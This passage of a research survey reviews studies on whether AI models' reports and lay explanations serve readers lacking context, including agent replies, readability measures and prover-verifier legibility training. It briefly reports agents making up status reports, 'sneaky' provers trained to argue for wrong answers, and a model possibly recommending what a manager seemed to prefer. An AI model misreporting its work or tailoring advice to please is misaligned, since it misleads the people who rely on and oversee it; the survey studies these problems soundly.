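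### A notice about the reader or a list of requirements

Jiang and colleagues then chose 256 points where an agent was about to reply, 32 for each model, and had the agent write the reply under six conditions.

In one setup, researchers added a notice to the standing instructions at the start of the agent's context, saying that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies. In another, they added a message just before the reply that repeated the notice and listed requirements. The agent was to answer the user's latest message first, then give what it did, the result, the next step and where to check the evidence. It was also to define any name the user hadn't seen.

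In three other conditions, the model wrote in a new conversation but still received either the record of its work or a list of its results, so it wasn't a blinded copy. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the default replies, using the work record and the same requirements.

| Condition | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 52% | 1.41 |
| Notice about the reader | 50% | 1.34 |
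| Requirements | 43% | 1.07 |
| New conversation with the work record | 47% | 1.37 |
| New conversation with a list of results | 49% | 1.45 |
| New conversation with the record and requirements | 42% | 1.16 |
| Rewrite by a second model | 36% | 1.13 |

The requirements lowered the failure rate by 9.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 16.8). The notice lowered it by 2.7 points (interval −5.2 to 11.2), so its average effect may be zero. Jiang and colleagues infer that the models can write for the requester, but that knowing who will read the reply doesn't by itself lead them to do so. Similarly, models in the story tests recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould but still predicted that she would report it. A model told only that the requester hasn't seen its work still has to infer that "R07" needs an explanation, a step the requirements remove.

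The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the notice came at the start of the context and the requirements came at the end. A notice placed just before the reply might have worked better.

The results also differ widely between models. In four of the eight, the notice produced fewer failures than the requirements did. The notice has a poor average because failure rates rose with it in two models, Claude Opus 5 (from 72% to 84%) and Qwen3.6 Plus (from 41% to 56%). The requirements lowered those two models' rates to 53% and 25%. For the other six models together, the failure rate was about 51% by default, 43% with the notice and 44% with the requirements. With only 32 replies per model, and with the two models singled out after the fact, this pattern could be chance. Still, "a notice doesn't work" is too strong a conclusion. The requirements look like the safer choice, since they made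 only MiniMax M3 worse, by two replies.

Anthropic's suggested instruction for Claude Fable 5 combines both approaches. It tells the model that the reader hasn't seen the work, then asks for the outcome first, complete sentences, and a plain-language explanation of every file or other identifier. Anthropic says this reduces the problem but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* focuses on length because that model's replies are longer than those of earlier Opus models. It recommends stating the outcome first and keeping replies brief. Brevity alone wouldn't fix the reply about document search, because labels such as "R07" are already short.

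### Rewriting, accuracy and repeated attempts

The rewrite had the lowest failure rate in the table. Annotators who didn't know which version they were reading confirmed the improvement on 83 pairs of replies. On average, 52% of them failed the original and 32% failed the rewrite. In one case, "read_file truncates at ~8k characters" was rewritten to say that the file-viewing tool cuts off long files at roughly that length. The rewrite lowered the failure rate for every company's models except GLM-5.3, which stayed at 59%.

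DeepSeek V4 Pro had access to the whole work record, so its success didn't depend on ignorance of the work. A blinded copy can discover that the requester won't understand "R07", but only a model with the record can replace it with the name of the paper. A blinded reader could list its unanswered questions and an informed writer could then answer them in the text, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

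Rewriting for clarity can make a text less accurate. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which simplified texts gained errors and lost information, so they had another model compare every reply with the work record. It found an average of 0.73 factual errors and 0.68 omissions of key results in each default reply. The requirements reduced these averages to 0.53 and 0.54, and the rewrite reduced them to 0.54 and 0.59. The clearer replies were also somewhat more accurate, but they still averaged more than one error or omission each, which a requester who reads only the reply can't easily notice.

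Anthropic recommends an instruction telling the model to check each claim about its progress against a tool result before reporting it. The company says the instruction nearly eliminated made-up status reports in its tests.

Another option is to write several replies and keep one that passes. Jiang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, at 100 points. They counted a reply as usable if the reader model accepted it twice. The chance of getting at least one usable reply was 36% with one default attempt and 81% with sixteen. With a new conversation and the requirements, it was 52% with one attempt, 84% with four and 97% with sixteen. Choosing replies this way would also favour those whose faults the reader model tends to miss, such as familiar words used with a private meaning.

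### Writing for someone outside the conversation

In the clinic case, the requester has the missing context too, and only Tom lacks it. The same happens when someone works through a problem with a model and then asks it for an email, instructions or a handover note.

Discussing a draft can create gaps between what the writer and the reader know. Suppose the manager tells the model that its first note to Tom is too long and shouldn't blame the Leeds branch. If the next draft begins "This shorter version leaves out the cause of the fault", the manager will understand it, but Tom, who never saw the longer version, will wonder what the fault was and why someone left out the cause. Documentation can have the same problem, for example if people read in a manual that staff should "now use the diary instead" but have never heard of the alternative.

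The definition of an information gap still works if R is what Tom has seen, but his case is harder than the requester's. Software can reconstruct a requester's R from the conversation, while the manager's prompt may not show which emails Tom has received or which meetings he has attended. Tom also has to interrupt the manager to find out what "R07" means, whereas a requester can ask the agent.

OpenAI's guide includes an instruction to consider who will read this kind of text and to provide whatever background they need, since they probably lack the user's context. The guide gives no measurements. The instruction is more specific than a bare notice, but the model still has to work out which background is missing. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that some models would do better with a concrete list. For Tom, the list could include what he has already seen, what he must do on Monday,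 and an instruction to explain every name and abbreviation from the thread.

If the requester doesn't know what the recipient has seen, it is safer to assume they have seen nothing, but this can make a text much longer. *Bridging Context Gaps* (2024) had models write background for excerpts from long conversations, for people who hadn't heard the rest. The excerpts averaged 128 words. One method used all the relevant details of the conversation and produced background averaging 267 words, about twice the length of the excerpt. Another used only key social factors and produced about 55 words. Crowd workers rated the longer background as more complete. For Tom, a complete account of the thread would probably bury the instruction about the diary, so a good note has to give him ample background but leave out what he doesn't need.

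In the workplace survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to other people. When senders didn't review or edit what a model had written, recipients had to check its claims, read through unnecessary text or redo the work. One objected to doing "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Fourteen respondents complained about senders who warned that a text came from AI and needed checking, but left the checking to the recipient. The survey doesn't separate missing context from errors and padding, so it can't show how often a text fails because it refers to a conversation the recipient never saw.

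## Do explanations that models write for lay readers help those readers?

Readers can misunderstand a text without noticing, and so never complain about it. Tom could read the note about "the backup", call it clear and still give reception the wrong instruction. It therefore matters how researchers judge whether an explanation is clear. Some score it by word and sentence length, some ask people or models to rate it, and some test what readers understood.

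These measures often disagree. In one study, GPT-4's summaries scored better than human-written ones on readability formulas and received similar ratings, but readers answered fewer questions correctly after reading GPT-4's. Results look more promising when the model has evidence about its readers, such as their questions or examples of what beginners do.

### Readability formulas

Much of this research concerns plain language summaries, which are short accounts of scientific papers for people outside the field. Researchers most often score them with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

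grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The failing sentence from the clinic's note was "After Leeds we paused the switch, so reception should keep using the backup." It has 13 words and 18 syllables:

0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × (18 / 13) − 15.59 = 5.8

The version that Tom can use has 36 words in two sentences, with 54 syllables:

0.39 × 18 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 9.1

By this measure the better version is more than three grades harder, because it uses extra words to say what happened at Leeds and to name the diary. The failing sentence would get the same score with its words in reverse order. The formula doesn't measure what the reader knows or whether the text explains anything.

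Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Six of the eight had correlations below 0.3 with the ratings, including Flesch-Kincaid at 0.16. The best was Dale-Chall, which accounts for how familiar the words are, at 0.37. People rated one summary 4.05 out of 5 on average, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary used the polysyllabic term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this is a very serious lung disease.

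Language models were better judges. Five of them rated the same summaries, and their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.45 and 0.56. Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts and reported the one that worked best, so these figures may be slightly high. Even a correlation of 0.56 leaves more than two thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. The result also shows only that models can partly predict how easy people find a text, which may differ from how well people understand it.

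Formula scores don't settle whether models or people write more simply, either. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026), models' plain language summaries of cancer research had a median of 42.3 on Flesch Reading Ease, where a higher score means easier. Human-written summaries from another collection had a median of 28.8. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) found the opposite for very short summaries aimed at researchers. Summaries by all five models they tested scored as harder to read than the human-written ones on seven formulas. In *From complexity to clarity* (2024), human-written lay summaries in the journal *PNAS* were barely more readable than the scientific summaries of the same articles, averaging 13.0 and 12.5 on Flesch Reading Ease.

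### Ratings

A reader's rating of a text can reflect whether it explains its terms, but the rating is still only an impression. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, showed people from other sciences summaries of computer science papers alongside versions simplified by GPT-4o-mini. The readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. They didn't answer any questions about the papers, so some of them may have preferred a version they misunderstood.

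Computer scientists then edited the simplified texts, with instructions to keep technical terms where accuracy required them. In one summary, the model had replaced "computational lexicon" with "computer-based dictionary", and the editor restored the original term. The edited versions scored about one grade level higher on Flesch-Kincaid. An expert may restore a term because the simpler phrase is inaccurate, or because they use the term every day and no longer notice that it is difficult.

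The same problem arises when experts do the rating. In one part of *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* (2026), two radiology fellows with seven and eight years of experience each rated 500 lay summaries. They were well placed to notice a missing finding or a misleading statement, but much less so to judge whether a patient would understand the text, because they already knew what it was supposed to mean.

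### Explanations for three levels of education

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. Raters read the explanations for 400 of the questions and chose the level each seemed to suit. A majority of an explanation's three raters picked the intended level only about half of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Explanations for all three levels tended to seem written for someone with a high school education.

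For 40 questions, Joshi and colleagues also searched the web themselves for an explanation at each level. Raters matched 79% of these to the intended level. The comparison probably favours the web explanations, because raters may have recognised the level from the style. The graduate explanations came from sources such as research papers, and the elementary ones came from a forum for simple explanations.

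GPT-4 adapted its explanations for more educated readers mostly by making them longer. They averaged 4.6 sentences for the elementary level and 8.5 for the graduate level, and the share of less common words rose from 43% to 55%. Some explanations for high school or graduate readers seemed suitable for elementary school. These tended to answer questions that resembled those on the forum for simple explanations, which may have led GPT-4 to answer simply despite its instructions to write for a more educated reader.

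In a second study, adults at each level judged whether explanations were informative to them. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced something new and connected it to something the person already knew. GPT-4's explanations were informative about a fifth less often than the web explanations, even though Joshi and colleagues used only ones that raters had matched to the right level. For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level explanation was informative for 19% of the questions.

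These results rest on what people said about the explanations, and GPT-4 is an old model. In any case, education is a crude description of a reader, since Tom could have a master's degree and never have heard of HL7.

### What readers understood

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) applied formulas, ratings and a comprehension test to the same texts. They chose 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written plain language summaries, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. One prompt emphasised simplicity, for example, and another accuracy. The readers were 150 people without medical training. After each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found.

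All six kinds of GPT-4 summary scored as easier to read than the human-written ones on readability formulas. Readers gave the two sources similar ratings for simplicity, coherence and accuracy, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human-written summary. The source made no significant difference when they had to write down what they remembered. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when instructed to be simple received the lowest ratings for simplicity.

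Some features of the study may have helped the human writers. They could draw on the whole paper, while GPT-4 had only the abstract. Their summaries were also shorter, which may have made the main points easier to find. Llama 3 wrote the questions, and if it based them on the human-written summaries, those summaries would have been more likely to contain the answers. The main comparison included people who had failed an attention check, although Guo and colleagues report similar patterns among the 34% of responses that passed stricter checks.

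A current model might well write better summaries than GPT-4 did. But it won't necessarily help readers notice which summaries they understood less well, because that failure is in the readers' judgment, not the summaries. People who rated a summary higher did tend to answer slightly more questions correctly, particularly when they thought it was accurate or gave them the background they needed. Their descriptions of their own knowledge were less helpful, because people who called themselves experts on a topic got the fewest answers right.

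Ratings from models can be misleading too. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults in half. If a fraction p of them lies on one side of the test, then:

information from the test = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits.

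Ai and colleagues built a system in which several models wrote explanations and three models scored them. For explanations of circuits, the scoring models gave high scores to some that ignored the circuit's structure, which was a critical error. Ai and colleagues therefore checked the top-scoring explanations by hand before using any. On two other subjects, the scoring models rated the system's explanations above experts' templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

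They then compared 144 learners, all of whom got feedback on their practice answers. Of these, 40 received no explanation, 62 received the models' explanations and 42 received short ones by experts. The three groups did about equally well on the circuits and on two related tasks, so the highly rated explanations gave learners no advantage over practice alone.

The experts' explanations didn't help the group as a whole either. They did help on the circuits among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations were too long for a task with a fairly simple rule. The judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, so the judges may have rewarded what made the explanations less useful.

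### Letting readers ask questions first

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave readers some influence over what the model wrote. The study used Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical question. Fifty people without medical training each read expert-written summaries of three reviews and answered four questions about each. For each of three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract. A model then wrote them a summary that took the conversation into account, and they answered four questions about the review.

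The 50 people scored an average of 9.03 out of 12 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones (95% interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). With the personalised summaries, 27 people did better, 13 did worse and 10 scored the same. They also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine scales, which included simplicity and how well the text explained unfamiliar ideas. But a person's ratings were almost unrelated to how much that person understood.

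Chan and colleagues always showed people the expert-written summaries first, because using the chatbot might have taught them skills that would help with those summaries. With this order, people may have done better later because they had practised answering the questions. But scores didn't rise steadily within either half of the study, and they jumped when the chatbot was introduced, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

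It is also unclear how much the readers' questions contributed. People who sent more or longer messages didn't improve significantly more. This is weak evidence that the questions made no difference, because everyone had to ask at least three and the average was only 3.5 messages per review. The chatbot's answers also gave people extra information before the test, and the personalised summaries were shorter, at 285 words on average compared with 398. Either could have improved comprehension without any personalisation. Adding a group that read an ordinary GPT-5.2 summary, and another that used the chatbot and then read the expert-written summary, would help separate these effects.

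The expert-written summaries may not have been hard to beat. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) cites research showing that Cochrane's summaries are generally difficult to read and don't always follow its own guidelines. The paper's trial compared 18 Cochrane summaries with 18 written by ChatGPT-4o. According to Chan and colleagues, the model's summaries were at least as good on measures such as readability and informativeness.

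### A profile instead of questions

Chan and colleagues also tested whether a model could anticipate readers' needs from their profiles. The profiles came from a survey that covered education, health literacy, familiarity with various illnesses and other topics. Five models wrote summaries with and without the profiles. Another model scored how fully each summary answered the questions the reader had asked the chatbot, giving half credit for partial answers.

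GPT-5.2 scored 43% without a reader profile and 56% with one. The other four models gained less than six percentage points. Some of the questions may have had no answer in the abstract, so a perfect score was probably impossible, but a detailed profile was still a poor substitute for the reader's own questions.

Personalisation also made the models more likely to add claims without good support. When GPT-5.2 had the profile, its score for whether medical literature supported its added explanations fell from 64% to 51%. The check used only five excerpts per claim, so it will have counted some true claims as unsupported, but the same limitation applied without the profile. When the model was only restating the abstract, its score fell much less, from 98% to 95%.

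A few summaries reinforced prejudices about groups of people, mostly when the profile was a short first-person life story. The highest rate was 6.5%, for the small model Qwen3-4B, and the two GPT models had none. These rates are rough, because the model that judged the summaries agreed with the majority of medical reviewers on only 60% of a sample. Chan and colleagues measured these risks in summaries based on profiles or past behaviour, not in the ones that the 50 readers used for the comprehension test.

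The conversations also carried risks. Five people scored more than one point lower with the personalised summaries, and Chan and colleagues read their chatbot conversations. One had asked about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare, and the chatbot described what such programmes often include. The review had found little or no effect, but the reader then chose answers that contradicted it. Another asked only what various terms meant and later got several questions about the results wrong. These low scores may be partly due to chance, since all five had done unusually well with the expert-written summaries.

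### Guidance from experts' behaviour

The strongest evidence that models can help beginners comes from *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies online maths tutoring, in which a tutor has to respond to a child's mistake. In one conversation, the tutor asks for the value of 6 × 9 + 2 and the child answers 99. An earlier research team had interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say and turned their answers into a three-step method.

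Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations that ended in a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to work out how the experts had been thinking. It produced an eight-step guide. They also had it write one guide without any conversations and another with the conversations but limited to three steps.

People with no experience of tutoring maths then read one of the guides, or none, and wrote replies to five new mistakes. The final analysis included between 85 and 99 people in each group. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices' average score was below that of experts who replied to the same mistakes.

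| Guidance | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Model's guide, without conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's guide, with conversations and three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 |
| Model's guide, with conversations | −0.09 |

The guide in the bottom row did better than the experts' own account by about half a point, a statistically significant difference. The novices who used the guide scored about the same as the experts, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that they were equally good.

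Most of the advantage was in the scores for caring, which were 0.82 points higher than with the experts' account. The difference in usefulness was much smaller and not statistically significant. In the model's guide, tutors were to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. In the experts' account, encouraging the child was one of ten options in each of two steps. The experts may have encouraged children so routinely that they didn't think to make it a separate step, which would be a case of the curse of knowledge. The model's guide may also have been easier to follow because it specified what to write first.

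Ai and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt a model's scores, but Cho and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's. Agreement was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). Scores from another model, Grok 4 Fast, showed a similar pattern. However, no children read the replies, so it is unknown whether the guide helped any child understand the maths.

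The task also differs from explaining something to a lay reader. A novice can start with "Good try" without understanding why experts do so, whereas Tom has to understand what "the backup" means before he can act on it. GPT-4o also had hundreds of novices' replies next to those of experts, so it didn't have to imagine what novices would get wrong. Without the conversations, its guide was no better than the experts' account. The experts had tried to describe their own skill, which people often find difficult. The model therefore didn't need to be good at simulating a novice to do better than they did.

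### When to ask the reader

If Tom can talk to the model that wrote his note, he can ask what happened at Leeds or what an HL7 feed is, so the model doesn't have to simulate his perspective to predict that these phrases will puzzle him. This works only if he notices a gap and can say what is missing, and if the model has a reliable source for the answer.

They can't replace it for "the backup", because Tom has no reason to ask. He may also know too little to ask a useful question, like the reader in Chan and colleagues' study who asked about terms but not results. In these cases the writer has to question Tom, for example about what he will tell reception on Monday. If he needs to learn a skill, such as reading an error log, he should try it on a new example.

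The writer still has to decide what to ask Tom about. A blinded copy can help, because any phrase it misreads is worth asking about.

A leaflet for thousands of patients can't be adapted to each patient's questions, but a few people from the intended audience can answer questions about a draft before it goes out. If nobody suitable is available, the model has to simulate the readers. Examples of how similar readers misunderstood similar texts would probably help it more than a description of the audience, much as the novices' replies helped GPT-4o write a better guide for tutors.

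## Can models be trained to give explanations that a weaker reader can check?

A model writes far too many explanations during training for people to test each one, so researchers often use a weaker model as the reader and reward the stronger model for explanations that the weaker one can check. In 2024 this method made solutions to simple maths problems easier for people to check, but the model solved fewer problems than it could have. Later experiments suggest that most of this loss is avoidable. However, the weaker model mainly lacks skill, and the evidence so far hardly covers readers like Tom, who also lack knowledge.

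### How explanations become hard to read

Legibility is how easily a less capable reader, human or model, can follow and check an output. Ordinary training can reduce it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For maths problems, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping its working readable.

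Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family in this way on school maths. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

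Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a current example of such language: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. They trained three small models on maths, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate worked solutions. Other small models then tried to guess each answer from part of the working, without seeing the problem. For two of the three models, working learned through rewards was harder to follow. The third could already solve many of the problems before training, and its working was almost equally easy to follow after either method. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the language drifts when a model has to discover new ways to solve problems.

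### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions legible with a game between two models, adapted from a 2021 proposal. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The prover's prompt gives it one of two roles. In both, it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but a helpful prover's solutions should be correct and a sneaky prover's should be wrong.

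Each round of the game has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this new verifier.

Both models restart from their initial weights each round, and only the verifier's training examples change. Those examples include tricks that fooled the previous verifier, so the sneaky prover has to learn different ones.

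The prover writes several solutions to each problem. Let V′ be a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score of the batch. The most successful version of the game used these rewards:

reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is right and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. A helpful prover loses a point when its answer is right but its solution is less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but this worked less well, apparently because the two roles soon developed different styles and the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

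In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. By the fifth round, the helpful prover worked out each age in turn and got 45 for the father. In the third round, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the rest correctly, and got 75.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, again with 45 seconds per solution. Half the solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have been no better than guessing. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths, and it solved substantially more problems.

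The model trained with the prover-verifier game still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved about half as much, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the game-trained model and 80% for the other.

The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier a tenth the usual size, the prover produced text such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels." With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they say better training settings might have helped in both cases.

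### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In the original game, the same text has to help the prover solve the problem and help the verifier check the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving these jobs to separate models, and Kim and Lee did so in 2026. One model, the solver, is trained only to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each finished solution so that the verifier can check it. Jiang and colleagues' study of agents' reports used a similar setup for rewriting, but the model that did the rewriting had no special training.

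Kim and Lee's translator also has two roles. As a faithful translator it must keep the solver's answer, and as a sneaky translator it must argue for a wrong one. If t is the faithful translation, t′ the sneaky one and v the verifier's score, the objective is:

translator's reward = ½ r(v(t), t keeps the solver's answer) + ½ r(v(t′), t′ gives a wrong answer)

The function r always returns a higher value when the condition is true than when it is false. When the condition is true, r also increases with the verifier's score.

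The game is in equilibrium when the verifier has chosen its best strategy, knowing how the translator will respond, and the translator can't do better against that strategy. Kim and Lee prove that this happens exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translation with a correct answer and rejects every text with a wrong one. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator keeps it and the verifier rejects the translation.

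However, the proof assumes that a verifier can be perfect. A perfect verifier could work out the answer itself and ignore the explanation, so an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the explanation is good. In practice, training encourages good explanations only if the verifier is too weak to work out the answer without them.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator, and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, as verifier. They tested accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems.

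| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so separating solving from translating removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused some of the gap. They also didn't test whether people can check the translations more accurately, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

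Other methods avoid the loss of accuracy without a translator. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) gave a model an extra reward whenever a smaller model could correctly finish its partial solution. With that reward, the model solved 77.0% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 76.2% without it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) had a weaker model write some of the words during training, so the stronger model succeeded only if the weaker one could continue from its text. The stronger model stopped using jargon and remained accurate on school maths.

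Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting language drift during reinforcement learning also limits the reward a model can earn. This appears to conflict with the results above, but it doesn't show that readable working has to reduce accuracy, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working. If people often got a problem wrong, a model that always answered it correctly in plain English would count as having drifted far from human language. They argue that human-like working would lead to the wrong answer on such problems, but reasoning that people wouldn't usually come up with can still be written in ordinary words. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested their result in experiments.

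### Which reasoning can a weaker model use?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, define legibility by whether a weaker model can make use of a stronger model's reasoning. They cut off the reasoning at various points, give the weaker model the problem and the part before the cut, and ask it to finish. The main score, which they call transfer utility, is an average:

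transfer utility = average over x of the weaker model's accuracy given the first x% of the reasoning

Suppose the weaker model is right 20% of the time with a quarter of the reasoning, 40% with half, 60% with three quarters and 80% with all of it. The score is the average of those four percentages, which is 50%.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 stronger open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic questions from a law school admissions test. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows seven of the 12 stronger models and their ranks by how much their reasoning helped the weaker models, where 1 is the most helpful.

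| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and state in their summary that the best-performing models rank lowest. The table doesn't support a claim that strong. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models, but they also rank first and third for transfer utility. The correlation calculated from the overall ranks of all 12 models is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

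Longer reasoning tended to be more useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of 0.68. Brevity can therefore hurt a weaker reader if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in. The rankings stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only the reasoning before the answer appeared, so early mentions of the answer don't explain them.

They also tested three reward models, which score outputs and can guide a model's training. On problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, these scores were almost uncorrelated with transfer utility (−0.09 to 0.02 for individual pieces of reasoning). Training with such reward models would therefore do little to encourage this kind of legibility.

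### The weaker model as a stand-in for a person

Kirchner and colleagues had small verifiers and human contractors judge solutions from the same provers, which allows a rare direct comparison. As training made the helpful prover's solutions easier for the verifier to check, they also became easier for the contractors. But this compares averages across rounds, so it doesn't show whether the verifier and the contractors had trouble with the same solutions.

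In another version of the game, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but people did not improve significantly. The result for people comes from a pilot with just 10 participants, who read the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. The only evidence that people found the sneaky prover's later mistakes harder to catch comes from the same pilot.

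The contractors in the main study also differed from Tom, who lacks knowledge. Most adults can do school maths, so the contractors mainly lacked time. If the small model can already interpret "HL7", rewarding explanations that it can check does not train the stronger model to define the term.

Models can also read things that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite a study in which a model compressed text until people couldn't read it, but models could still use it almost as well as before. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found a similar mismatch in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained four small models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about questions involving dates, on summaries or explanations of that reasoning, or on simple step-by-step solutions from a program. R1's reasoning produced the best results in three of the four models. But when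 100 people each rated one of these kinds of text, R1's reasoning got the lowest ratings. It scored 3.46 out of 5 for whether people could follow each step without confusion. The program's solutions scored 4.84, though they were among the least useful for training.

Text that is good for training a model isn't necessarily text that the model can check, and the raters didn't take a comprehension test. Still, R1's reasoning also ranked third in Roytburg and colleagues' study, so reasoning that helps weaker models may be tiring for people to read.

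A weaker model can resemble an uninformed reader more closely when it really lacks the relevant facts. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether reasoning was correct. In maths reasoning with planted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms. In graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared once they accounted for length. They think this was because the weak models didn't know the science and couldn't work it out from the text. Tom would have the same difficulty with a technical claim about booking software, however clearly the model set out the steps.

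### Easy to follow or true to the model's reasoning?

A solution is legible if a reader can check whether it is right, and an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for legibility. Kim and Lee use "faithful" more narrowly to mean that the translation has the same final answer as the solution, so their translator could reach that answer by a completely different argument.

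This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. It can matter in the clinic. Suppose a model recommends staying with the paper diary and gives a clear argument based on the software fault. The manager can check the argument, but can't tell from it whether the model recommended the diary because the manager seemed to prefer it. If so, the manager may trust the model's next recommendation too much.

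In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when three other models could continue its unfinished reasoning to the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This reward alone lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points. When they added separate training on correct answers, accuracy was 1.8 points higher than at the start.

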